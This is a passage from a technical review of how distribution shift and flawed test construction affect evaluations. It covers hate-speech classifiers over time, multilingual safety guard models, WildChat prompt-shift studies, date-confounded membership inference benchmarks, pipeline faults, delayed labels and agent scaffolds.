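| Chinese Weibo comments | 8 years | 0.7 |
| English tweets (Founta and others) | 10 days | 0.5 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods bring greater losses, and four of the five rows fit this pattern. The exception is the Chinese data, which cover by far the longest period but show almost no loss. The researchers suggest this may be because those comments concern only sexism and so cover fewer topics. If they are right, the loss depends on how fast the topics change, and the number of years is a poor guide to that. The data sets also differ in language, platform and method of collection, so five rows can't establish whether this explanation is correct.

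They also tested OpenAssistant, a 30-billion-parameter model that received an instruction but no training on these posts. On the Waseem and Hovy tweets, it scored 7.2 points higher on the chronological test set than on the random one. The later tweets were evidently not harder in general. The trained classifiers did worse on them because the earlier tweets used for training were different, whether in vocabulary, topics or authors.

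Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models*, looked more closely at some of the same tweets, alongside four other tasks. They trained ten language models on each of two training sets of the same size, one that stopped before the test period and one that included posts from it. Training without posts from the test period lowered accuracy on hate speech by 4.5 points, but average accuracy on sentiment rose by 0.1 points.

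Elapsed time can't explain that contrast. The hate-speech test began the day after the training data ended and covered eleven days in March 2015, while the sentiment test used tweets from 2018, a full year after the training data ended. However, the two sets of tweets were collected differently. The hate-speech tweets came from searches for particular events, so their subjects change from one period to the next. When Ushio and Camacho-Collados looked for errors that disappeared in all 30 runs once training included the test period, the hate-speech examples they printed were about contestants on one television show, *My Kitchen Rules*. In this data set, the targets of insults change from week to week, so temporal drift is confounded with domain shift.

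Label shift also caused part of the loss. The training set with posts from the test period contained a larger share of hateful tweets. After the researchers equalised the shares, its average relative advantage fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the larger models it disappeared. To hold the subject fixed as well, a tester could compare a classifier's errors on tweets about the same show before and after the cut-off date. The earlier tweets include some about the show, but perhaps too few for a firm answer.

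### Yearly scores and the share of hateful posts

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tests 20 language models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, keeping the models and the platform the same across years. The paper lists several things that could change over time, including word meanings, topics and attitudes to particular words. It describes these as notoriously hard to disentangle and does not try to separate them. On later posts, most models were worse at identifying hateful content and better at identifying the rest. The authors suspect this happens because classifiers rely on outdated associations between words and hate.

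The published scores point to a simpler explanation, a fall in the share of hateful posts in the data from roughly half in 2017 to 29% in 2022. One model, FLAN-T5-small, has an F1 of zero on hateful posts in every year, as it would if it labelled every post non-hateful. A model that does this gets an F1 of 2q/(1 + q) on non-hateful posts, where q is their share of the data. FLAN-T5-small's F1 on non-hateful posts was 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022, which implies that q rose from about 50% to 71%.

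That change alone lowers F1 on hateful posts, because there are more harmless posts to flag by mistake for each hateful one. The 2017 scores for mT0-large imply that it flagged 49% of hateful posts and 44% of the others. Keeping both rates and changing only the share of hateful posts predicts 2022 F1 scores of 0.38 on hateful posts and 0.63 on the rest, which match the published scores. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, and the same calculation accounts for about four-fifths of that fall. The declines in both models are therefore mainly due to label shift, though GPT-4o may also have deteriorated somewhat. A false negative rate at a fixed false positive rate would not have changed with the share of hateful posts.

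A second experiment by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of new vocabulary much better. In each of 341 sentence pairs, the second sentence replaces one ordinary word with a neologism of the same meaning (a new word, or an old word in a new sense) but is otherwise identical. Topic, author and message stay fixed. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict on more than 10% of the pairs, so new vocabulary alone can alter a classifier's output. The experiment doesn't measure how often such words occur in real traffic, so it can't show how much of any yearly decline they cause.

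Where the neologism is an old word, such as "ice" for petrol and diesel vehicles, each pair shows it only in its new sense. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) compiled a lexicon of 19 words with both neutral and derogatory senses. They stress that such words usually keep the old sense when they gain the new one, as "snowflake" has kept its weather sense. A detector therefore can't adapt by treating every use of such a word as hateful, and a test of this mechanism would need examples of both senses from each period.

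*Hatevolution* also compares the models' rankings on its time-based tests with their rankings on four fixed benchmarks. It finds correlations between −0.31 and 0.19 and concludes that fixed benchmarks are unreliable predictors. However, with so few models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. Two extend above 0.3, so a moderate positive relationship remains possible in those comparisons.

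### The same prompts in other languages

The closest thing to a controlled test of user groups keeps the period and content fixed and changes the language. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) evaluates a guard model on 1,709 conversations, each in 17 languages. The guard missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Since every conversation appears in every language, neither the date nor the topic can explain the gap. However, the false positive rate may also differ between languages.

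Such a gap is not inevitable. *IndicGuard* (2026) reports that a guard model trained on English and ten Indian languages had an F1 score (from 0 to 1) only about 0.01 lower in the Indian languages than in English. A rise in misses after a company expands into India could therefore come from a lack of training data in Indian languages, much like the Portuguese case in the opening example.

The direction of the effect also depends on the system. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots themselves refuse harmful requests, using 315 requests in ten languages and 61 combinations of model and settings. GPT models often complied most in Swahili or Javanese, while the Grok models complied with 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Of the 61 combinations, 22 were least safe in English.

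Because every model received every request in every language, the researchers could fit separate terms for each. In their formula, the probability that model j safely refuses request i in language L is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. θⱼ is the model's general robustness and δⱼL its adjustment for the language. βᵢ is the difficulty of the request in English, γL the extra difficulty of the language as a whole, and τᵢL whatever is peculiar to that request in that language. The factor αᵢ sets how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

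Even these crossed data require an outside assumption, for much the same reason as join date and length of use did. Adding a constant to γL and subtracting it from every τᵢL changes no prediction. To address this, Zhang and colleagues choose 40 requests that seem to behave alike in all ten languages and push their τ values towards zero. They also assume that most other τ values are small. The share of a failure they assign to the language as a whole therefore depends partly on these choices.

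Translating a prompt changes its language but keeps the original writer's request, and often their cultural references, so it does not sample a different population of users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual data behind recent guard models consist largely of machine translations of English safety data. Prompts written by native speakers would fix this, but they would not be matched across languages. Zhang and colleagues mention one benchmark, LinguaSafe, that includes some native prompts, but these have no counterparts in the other languages, so comparing them with English prompts would bring back differences in topic.

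## Chatbot prompts split by time, user group and region

WildChat, the source of the benign prompts in JailbreaksOverTime, contains about a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their chats. Each conversation has a timestamp, a hashed (scrambled) version of the sender's IP address, and the region inferred from that address, so researchers can split them by date, user or region.

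In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used a framework called LENS to split chatbot prompts by time, user group and region. Models tuned on prompts from other user groups lost 87% of head-to-head comparisons, while models tuned on older prompts lost 44%. The two numbers come from different kinds of comparison, so they don't show that a change of users matters twice as much as the passage of time.

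LENS measures how well models follow instructions, not whether they are safe. It uses a version of WildChat without toxic conversations and does not test whether models refuse harmful requests. A safety test could use the same splits but would have the same problems.

### How the contests work

The data consist of the first prompt and first reply from each of about 479,000 conversations labelled as English, dated April 2023 to May 2024. Each of the 192 settings compares two models trained from the same base model. One is trained on a different slice of the data from the test slice, and the other, called the oracle, is trained on data like the test data. Both answer the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o picks the better answer to each or declares a tie.

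| Split | Settings | Shifted model trains on | Oracle trains on | Prompts per training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | Months up to M | Months up to the test month N, where N is later than M | 10,000 |
| User group | 56 | Another group | The tested group | 10,000 |
| Region | 72 | Another region | The tested region | 5,000 |

The "months" are twelve equal-sized blocks of prompts in date order, so they don't match calendar months. Each user group combines a time of first appearance in the data (early, medium or late) with a daily query volume (low, medium or high). Late, low-volume users wrote too little to include, which leaves eight groups. The nine regions are five US states, Paris, Tokyo, Moscow and Krasnodar Krai in southern Russia.

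Training three base models on each of the 27 shifted training sets produces 81 models. The 192 settings reuse these sets, and the reported total of 4.68 million training prompts counts a set once for every setting that uses it. The 27 sets together contain 225,000 prompts.

Both models answer the same prompts, so the prompts' difficulty can't explain a loss. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, recommends this approach. For example, a wheat detector trained in Europe may do worse in North America than in Europe if wheat grows more densely in North America, but a detector trained in North America might also do poorly there.

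In the user and region splits, a general difference in quality between training sets can't explain a high average loss rate. For example, models trained on Paris data and models trained on California data are compared twice, once on Parisian prompts and once on Californian ones. If the California data simply produced better models, those models would win both times, and the wins and losses would balance out in the average.

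### Measuring how much the prompts differ

The researchers also measured the shift in the prompts themselves, mainly with MAUVE, a score originally developed to compare machine-written text with human text. The program turns each text into a vector, sorts the vectors from both sets into clusters, and records what share of each set falls in each cluster. This gives two histograms, P and Q. The program then blends them in varying proportions λ,

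R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q,

and computes the Kullback–Leibler divergences KL(P‖R_λ) and KL(Q‖R_λ), which measure how far each histogram is from the blend. Blending keeps these finite even if some clusters contain texts from only one set. Each blend gives a point with coordinates exp(−c·KL(Q‖R_λ)) and exp(−c·KL(P‖R_λ)), where c is a scaling constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. It is 1 if the histograms are identical and close to 0 if they barely overlap.

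Since the score depends on c, the *MAUVE* documentation recommends using it only for relative comparisons. It also recommends at least a few thousand texts per side, because small samples make the score noisier and push it upwards. LENS used 1,000 per side, but it also scored 72 pairs of random samples from WildChat, which gives a reference point for the other scores.

| Split | Shifted model loses | Shifted model wins | Tie | MAUVE |
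|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 44% | 37% | 16% | 0.54 |
| User group | 87% | 2% | 9% | 0.61 |
| Region | 88% | 1% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Random samples | – | – | – | 0.96 |

The paper's headline figure, a "73% average loss", is the mean of the three loss rates, not a 73% drop in performance. Two equally good models that tied 16% of the time would each lose 42% of their contests, so most of the 44% loss rate for time would appear even without any shift. The 7-point gap between losses and wins better describes the effect of time.

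Loss rates also do not measure how much worse the losing answers were. A model whose answers are slightly worse on nearly every prompt can have a higher loss rate than one that fails badly on a few.

### The time oracle has a smaller advantage

The user-group oracle trains entirely on prompts from the tested group, whereas the time oracle draws its 10,000 prompts at random from every month up to and including the test month. For test month N and a shifted model trained on months 0 to M, only 1/(N + 1) of the time oracle's prompts come from the test month, and (M + 1)/(N + 1) come from months that the shifted model's data also cover. For example, if the test month is 7 and the shifted model trained on months 0 to 3, the time oracle gets an eighth of its prompts from month 7 and half from months 0 to 3. Averaged over all possible pairs of months, these shares are about 13% and 50%.

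*WILDS* calls the user-group design "test-to-test" and the time design "mixed-to-test". It warns that a mixed-to-test comparison might underestimate how well a model could do with training data from the test distribution alone. An oracle trained only on month 7 might beat the model it is compared with much more often, but LENS doesn't include that comparison, so the mixed oracle can't be used to rank the effect of time against the effect of user group. The mixed oracle does match what developers usually do when they retrain, which is to add new data to the old.

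The time split also changes which models wrote the replies used for training. *Show or Tell?* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2025) reports that the WildChat data from this period span six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Later training sets may therefore contain better replies as well as newer prompts, and the better replies could account for some of the 7 points.

The judge, GPT-4o, is another possible source of error. It was told to ignore the order of the two answers, but it may not have done so. If the oracle's answer always appeared in the same position, a mild preference for that position could produce a 7-point gap. Comparing two models trained on random samples would show how often the "oracle" wins when there is no shift. The study used random samples as a baseline for MAUVE but not for loss rates.

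### What the user groups contain

The user groups are defined by join date and query volume, so they differ in time as well as in users. Late adopters, for example, have no early prompts. Most people wrote their prompts on the day they joined. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that nearly 95% of users in a later and larger release of WildChat had only one conversation. Of the 56 user-group settings, 42 compare people who joined at different stages, and the other 14 change only the volume of queries.

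However, differences in join date probably aren't the main reason for the 87%. For each base model, the loss rates across the 56 settings have a standard deviation of only 2 to 4 points. With so little spread, the average loss rate in the 14 settings with matching join stages can differ from the average in the other 42 by about 10 points at most, so even groups that joined at the same stage must have lost more than three-quarters of their contests.

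That narrow spread is surprising, because with 100 test prompts per setting and a loss rate near 87%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. Groups with very similar prompts must therefore have lost nearly as often as groups with very different ones. Seegmiller and Preum also report that losses tended to grow with the lag between training and test months. The standard deviation there is 5 points, again about what chance would give, so the effect of a longer lag is probably small.

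One possible reason for the high losses is that the oracle had seen other prompts by the same people. The researchers kept test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but they don't describe excluding the test users' other prompts. They also found that high-volume users often reused templates. An oracle trained on a template has an advantage on other copies of it, and this advantage comes from data on particular people rather than on a type of user. But low-volume users offer few prompts to learn from, and the narrow spread means their groups can't have had much lower loss rates. Reused templates are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

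A 2% win rate is extreme for two models with the same base and training procedure. It is hard to know how much of this result to attribute to users until someone runs the comparison with random samples. Independent checks may also be difficult because Seegmiller and Preum's code repository contained only a placeholder as of May 2026.

### Addresses, heavy users and a French prompt

LENS treats each IP address as a person. Someone who uses the chatbot at home and in a library counts as two users, while colleagues on an office network may count as one. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) merged addresses in the same place that had very similar conversations, which reduced 12,947 addresses to an estimated 10,082 users. In LENS, an early adopter whose address changes would be counted as a new, later adopter, so the same person's prompts could appear in both groups being compared.

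A few addresses also account for a large share of the data. To remove likely shared networks from the larger release, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) dropped addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and those with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 of more than 1.8 million addresses and about a fifth of all conversations. The paper still advises caution about results for individual users.

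Heavy users can change what a data set appears to be about. *AI Fiction in the Wild* found that fiction fell from 34% of its English-language WildChat sample to 7.1% when it counted only one conversation per user. Regional samples are especially vulnerable to this problem. Among the examples that Seegmiller and Preum print, both prompts from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Each pair could easily have come from one person, so the loss rate for Pennsylvania may reflect one user's prompts more than those of the state as a whole.

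The regional comparison also includes some differences in language. One of the printed prompts from Paris is in French, even though the researchers restricted the data to English. This is probably because of how WildChat labels conversations. According to the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* (2025), which describes the larger release, a conversation's label is the language detected most often in its messages. A conversation that opens in French but continues mostly in English could therefore be labeled English. LENS keeps only the opening message, so some French prompts would remain in the data.

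### A smaller shift with a larger loss

Prompts from different user groups are more alike than older and newer prompts are. They score 0.61 against 0.54 on MAUVE, and 0.49 against 0.24 on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases. Higher scores mean more similar prompts on both measures. Yet the loss rate is twice as high for the split by user group as for the split by time.

LENS can't show that this is concept shift, in which different groups want different answers to similar prompts. GPT-4o applied the same instructions to every group, and nobody asked the users which answer they preferred. The replies used for training came from OpenAI's models, so they don't record what each group considered a good answer.

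MAUVE is a poor guide to loss rates across the three splits. The score falls from 0.61 for the user-group split to 0.05 for the region split, but the loss rate rises by only one point. This is partly because MAUVE compares the test prompts with the shifted model's training data, while the result of a contest also depends on the oracle's training data. A user-group oracle trains on prompts from the same group as the test, so its score should be close to the 0.96 for random samples. The time oracle trains mostly on older months, so its score is probably lower. Publishing the oracle's scores would make the splits easier to compare.

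MAUVE can also miss differences that affect a tuned model. Two groups' prompts might cover the same mix of subjects, and so fall into the same clusters, but use different templates.

### Splitting the same data by user and time together

Seegmiller and Preum list as a limitation that they did not study combinations such as "specific user groups over time". WildChat has enough returning users for at least a small study of this. Zhu and colleagues identified 2,092 WildChat users who had each started at least ten conversations over more than 14 days, making 59,175 requests in total. These users' twentieth requests were less often bare and more often supplied context than their first. So prompts change even when the users stay the same, though this comparison doesn't show whether the cause is practice or the calendar date.

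Researchers could make a new split by picking a cut-off date and following people who wrote prompts both before and after it. Anyone who first appeared after that date would be a newcomer.

| Contest | Shifted model trains on | Oracle trains on | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Returning users, before the date | The same users, after the date | Other returning users, after the date |
| Users | Returning users, after the date | Newcomers, after the date | Other newcomers, after the date |

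Both oracles would train only on data like the test data, which removes the time oracle's disadvantage. Testing on people who are not in the training data prevents either oracle from benefiting from templates it has already seen. The training sets should be the same size, with a limit on the number of prompts from any one address, and a third comparison, between random samples, would supply the missing baseline. Using replies from a single OpenAI model would prevent a change of model from being mistaken for temporal drift.

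The samples would be small, because someone can be active for 14 days without crossing the cut-off date. The larger release of WildChat, which runs to the end of July 2025, would help. Newcomers would still have less experience than returning users, so the second comparison would reflect differences in experience as well as in who the users are.

This design also can't measure an interaction between time and user group, since newcomers have no prompts from before the cut-off date. Splitting by region avoids this problem because people in both California and Paris wrote prompts before and after any reasonable cut-off. A researcher could compare the two places in each period and see whether the gap between them changed.

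For a safety test, a researcher could run one fixed detector on the same cells without training new models. The public release of WildChat lacks the necessary harmful examples, but the *Dataset Card for WildChat-4.8M* describes a restricted version in which two automatic filters flagged about 1.5 million conversations as toxic, roughly a third of the total. Unless people relabelled a sample, the test would measure how often the detector agrees with the filters, and the filters' errors may vary by region and date.

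## When the way a test was built looks like drift

If a filter mislabels more prompts in one month than in another, a detector's measured miss rate will change even though the detector and its traffic have not. Anything else testers choose, such as their data sources, the software that records inputs or the interface they use to reach a model, can also have an effect that looks like temporal drift if it differs between the old data and the new. Such a difference can also make a method appear to work when it doesn't. Research on membership inference provides a well-documented case.

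### Members from before a date, non-members from after it

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a text was in a model's training data. Auditors use these attacks to look for privacy leaks and copyrighted books, or to check that a developer removed data from a model. Many attacks start by measuring how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict their training texts slightly better than other texts of the same kind.

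Testing an attack requires texts that were in the training data (members) and texts that weren't (non-members). Developers of large models often keep their training data secret, so researchers have relied on dates. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and event pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. A model trained between those dates could have learned from the first group but not the second. However, every member is at least six years older than any non-member, so a high score may only mean that the attack recognises old text.

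Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, separated the two explanations using the Pythia models, whose training data are public and come with a random sample that the models never trained on. When the seen and unseen Wikipedia articles came from the same period, the best of five attacks reached an AUC of 0.579 against the largest model, where guessing would give 0.5. The same attack reached 0.796 against that model after the researchers replaced the unseen articles with ones written from August 2023 onwards.

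On average, 13.9% of the seven-word sequences in the later articles appear in the training data, compared with more than 30% for non-members from the same period as that data. Duan and colleagues produced a similar rise in AUC without changing the dates, by keeping only non-members that shared at most 20% of these sequences with the training data. One attack's AUC on biomedical papers then went from 0.512 to 0.792. The date therefore seems to matter mainly because newer articles contain less familiar wording. Duan and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier studies that reported high scores, so they leave open whether dates explain all of those results.

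### Baselines that ignore the model

A more direct check is to attempt the same task without the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) does this with "blind" classifiers that use only the text or caption. They did better than the best published attack on all eight benchmarks tested. The table shows the five results measured by how many members each method caught at a fixed false positive rate.

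| Benchmark | False positive rate | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Research preprints, all earlier months against one month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Research preprints, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Image captions (LAION-MI) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Books (Project Gutenberg) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On the other three benchmarks, the blind classifiers won by 0.3 to 3.4 points of AUC. Very crude rules were enough in some cases. Looking up the latest date mentioned in each WikiMIA text identified 52.3% of members. For the first set of preprints, Das and colleagues guessed "member" whenever a paper cited nothing from 2022 or later, which identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. Even a one-month gap was detectable, since papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain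 either "GPT-4" or a tag from one conference's template.

Das and colleagues conclude that these evaluations can't show whether models leak their training data. When a blind baseline beats a published attack, the attack's score can't show whether it relied only on dates or templates or also used some real information from the model. The experiment by Duan and colleagues strengthens the case against the attacks, because most of the apparent success vanished once the dates matched.

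Matching members and non-members by publication year may not be enough if they were released online at different times. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined a set of old books whose compilers had chosen members and non-members with similar publication years, between 1850 and 1910. A classifier that only counted words still separated the two groups almost perfectly. Project Gutenberg had released them online at different times and had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files in between. After the researchers cut the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.889, partly because the more recently released files contained less old formatting.

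Two sets can also match on average but differ in their rarest examples. The image-caption benchmark uses foreign captions translated into English, then filtered to a subset that a classifier could not easily distinguish from the members. The blind baseline still identified 8.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate, because a minority of captions remained easy to recognise. This matters for jailbreak detectors because their thresholds at a 0.1% false positive rate depend on a handful of unusual prompts.

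A tester can run a blind baseline on any comparison between old and new prompts. The tester trains a simple classifier to guess which set a prompt came from, without using the detector's scores, and measures its AUC on held-out prompts. If the split was random, the AUC should be about 0.5. If the split is by date, the AUC will usually be higher because language changes, and the words the classifier relies on can show how the sets differ. For WikiMIA, Meeus and colleagues found that these words were mostly years. For a set of preprint abstracts, they included "training" and "github", which suggests a change in topics. If the predictive words include template text, the tester could remove it and measure the miss rate again.

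A second version of the check tests for shortcuts that distinguish the classes. If a classifier given only length and punctuation can separate attacks from harmless prompts, a detector's good results may partly reflect where each class came from. The collection used by Piet and colleagues would suit this check because its attacks and benign prompts come from different sites. In either version, a score near 0.5 is weaker evidence than a high score because, as Meeus and colleagues point out, a better classifier might find differences that a simple one misses.

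### Splitting shuffled data at a checkpoint

Random splits avoid the problem with dates. On seven subsets of the Pile, the collection used to train Pythia, the word-counting classifier of Meeus and colleagues had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55. But randomly chosen non-members often repeat passages from the training data, which blurs the distinction being tested. Duan and colleagues had therefore released a version that excluded non-members with too much overlap. With their strictest filter, the blind AUC rose to 0.78 on biomedical papers and 0.86 on computer code, because the filter introduced a new shift by applying only to non-members and leaving mostly unusual texts among them.

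*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using the order of training. Developers clean and shuffle the training texts before training starts, and some save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. At a given checkpoint, the texts the model has already trained on are members and the texts still to come are non-members. Both groups are random draws from the same cleaned, shuffled pool. The researchers chose step 97,000 of Pythia's 143,000, shortly before the end of the first pass through the data, after which no non-members would be left.

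Blind classifiers got AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505 on this split. Six published attacks, tried on five sizes of Pythia, got 0.487 to 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing. The standard errors were about 0.013, so an attack that scored 0.513 could still have a small advantage, with a true AUC of up to about 0.54. Wang and colleagues could not afford to test a stronger, much more expensive attack that has succeeded against language models. Their method needs public training data, checkpoints and the exact training order, which many developers do not release.

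Testers can pool old and new prompts before filtering, deduplicating and labelling them, so that both sets go through the same steps. They cannot randomize when the prompts date from.

### Less active users or a failed join

Faults can also enter before a tester receives the data. Deployed systems often use a pipeline to assemble each input from several tables, and a fault in that pipeline can look like a change in the population. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate this with a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave, based partly on how much each person has been listening.

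Suppose recorded listening falls sharply. People may really be listening less, in which case more of them will probably cancel. Or the join (the step that matches each user to a table of listening events) may have failed for some users, and the pipeline filled in zeros. Those users are listening as much as before and are no more likely to cancel. Leest and colleagues write X for a person's actual characteristics and X\* for what the pipeline records. A real drop in listening changes P(X), whereas a failed join changes only P(X\* | X). Someone who looks only at the recorded inputs cannot tell which changed.

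The difference matters when labels arrive late and engineers have to estimate performance without them. Importance weighting, a common method, gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new ones, and assumes that people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport, another method, pairs new records with old ones and carries the old labels over, which assumes that the recorded inputs changed but the outcomes did not. Leest and colleagues simulated a change in behaviour by oversampling inactive users, and a join failure by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

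| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| User behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when the change it assumes occurs, but less accurate than making no correction when the other change occurs. After the join failure, importance weighting treats active listeners with a recorded zero as people who had stopped listening, so it overestimates cancellations. When both changes happened together, making no correction was more accurate than either method. The error from making no correction was also smaller than under either change alone, perhaps because the two changes moved the F1 score in opposite directions.

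The proposed solution relies on records of what the pipeline did, such as a flag for each user showing whether the join succeeded. Engineers reproduce the fault on old labelled data, reweight those data to match the new population using only inputs that the fault did not affect, and run the model on the result. For missing-data faults in the streaming case, this gave an average F1 error of 6.8 points, against 9.9 for importance weighting and 11.2 for assuming no change. On a set of loans with similar faults, however, assuming no change gave the smallest F1 error, 2.9 points against 3.4.

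The researchers got these results by adding faults to tables of numbers and categories, and in the main experiments they specified for the method which fault they had added. When they added four faults at once and specified only some of them, the method's errors were larger. In a simulation of twelve weeks of monitoring, it also missed a sharp decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

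The same simulation shows that the most obvious fault is not always the most important. In week 6, the join for user profiles failed for many people, but repairing it would have improved the F1 score very little. A less obvious error in payment types did more damage. Three weeks later, the most valuable repair was fixing a mix-up in currency units, though that repair appeared slightly harmful when tested on the old population. The effect of a pipeline fault can therefore depend on the population, just as the effect of time can.

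A chatbot's logs could fail in a similar way. If a logging service started keeping only the last message of each conversation, a detector would receive shorter inputs and might miss attacks spread over several messages. People would appear to have started having shorter conversations. Rescoring stored copies of old prompts would not reveal the fault, because those copies were complete when the service saved them. The tester would have to send the old conversations through the whole current pipeline.

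### New rules and new judges

Labels can also change because a company redefines the outcome they record. Leest and colleagues leave this outside their method, but they say future work should handle it. Suppose a company decides in 2026 that its chatbot must refuse to recommend election candidates. Annotators apply the new rule to new prompts, while the old test set keeps its old labels. The miss rate rises because the detector never learned the rule. This is concept shift, but it comes from the company's policy, not its users. Relabelling the old set under the new rule would show how much of the rise comes from the rule change.

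A new judge can cause trouble even when the rules stay the same. Many safety tests use a language model to grade a chatbot's replies. If r is the true share of harmful replies, the judge flags a share s of the harmful ones and, by mistake, a share f of the harmless ones. The test then reports

measured rate = s · r + f · (1 − r).

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of replies are harmful in both years. Last year's judge flagged 80% of harmful replies and 1% of harmless ones, so the test reported 5.0%. This year's judge flags 95% and 4%, so the test reports 8.6%. The new judge catches more harmful replies, but most of the apparent rise comes from flagging more harmless ones. If the tester keeps the replies, both judges can grade the same samples, which should come from both years because a judge's error rates may also depend on when the replies were written.

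### Outcomes that arrive late

Some labels are provisional. A company might count an account as abusive once its investigators confirm misuse, which can take months. Investigators have had little time to confirm misuse by accounts opened last month, so new users will appear safer than earlier ones, and the detector will appear to miss fewer abusers among them.

*Drift or Immaturity?* (Yin, Amoaba and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in mortgages, where a default may come years after the loan. It defines a cohort's maturity as the share of its eventual outcomes that have already occurred. If a share p of accounts will turn out to be abusive and the cohort's maturity is m, the records will show about m · p. For example, suppose 2% of accounts are abusive in each of two cohorts of 10,000. If all 200 cases in the older cohort have come to light but only 60 in the newer one, which has a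 maturity of 0.3, abuse will seem to have fallen from 2% to 0.6%. On real mortgage data, classifiers trained on the labels available at the time underestimated default rates for the six most recent years of loans, with a median error of 59% to 66%.

Drift detectors can make this worse. ADWIN, a standard one, compares recent data with older data and discards the older part when the two differ. Yin and colleagues prove that, given enough provisional labels, ADWIN and similar methods keep only the youngest cohort even if nothing has changed. In the example, a large sample lets the detector find the gap between 2% and 0.6%, so it drops the cohort with complete labels and keeps the one with the worst estimate, a mistake that becomes more likely as more data is collected.

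The remedy is to divide the cases found so far by the number of accounts times their maturity. For the newer cohort, this gives 60 / (10,000 × 0.3) = 2%. Correcting labels for maturity reduced the errors in classifiers' predicted rates by 73% on small-business loans and 91% on federal civil cases. On mortgages, it reduced them by more than half after 2012, but by only 18% to 42% during the housing crisis, when default rates really were changing.

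The correction estimates maturity from older cohorts, so it assumes that outcomes still arrive at the same speed. Yin and colleagues work through an example of a cohort whose outcomes arrive 30% faster than before and whose true seven-year rate is 10% lower. After two years of data, a standard correction gives a rate 7% higher. A company that hired more investigators could similarly mistake faster confirmations for more abuse. Estimating the new speed from the young cohort itself takes far more data (58 times as much in one of their examples), and it brought no significant gain in any of the four data sets they tested. A simpler comparison would count only the misuse confirmed within, say, 60 days of sign-up in every cohort. That avoids estimating maturity but still assumes that investigators work at a constant pace.

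### Scaffolds, interfaces and follow-up questions

For AI agents, results also depend on the scaffold, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and retries. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analyses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a leaderboard that listed 50 agents at its launch in October 2025 and added 51 over the next three and a half months. The added agents used 17 types of scaffold that were absent from the first batch, so any comparison of the two batches confounds time with scaffold.

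Ndzomga tested how well an agent's results on some of a benchmark's tasks predict its score on all of them. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the predictions explained up to 90% of the variation in scores when they could draw on agents with any scaffold, and up to 65% when the tested scaffold was new. The ranking of agents held up much better, with at least 90% of pairs in the right order. But new scaffolds can't be the only reason for the weaker predictions, because the share of variation explained also fell, to 54%, when the agents were split at random with no scaffold deliberately left out. Small samples may be part of the reason, as one benchmark had only 13 agents. A stable ranking also does little to show whether an agent's failure rate has risen since last year.

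The interface can also matter. In November, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story and the dispute over its findings. A study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had asked seven chatbots voters' questions. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

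Anthropic objected that the testers had run some of the tests through an API, the interface meant for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers separately and found them comparable. This is the right check because it changes the interface while keeping the model the same. However, the summary does not say how many answers were compared, so it is unclear how small a difference the check could have detected. To have a good chance of detecting a drop from 33% to 23%, for instance, the testers would need roughly 300 answers from each interface.

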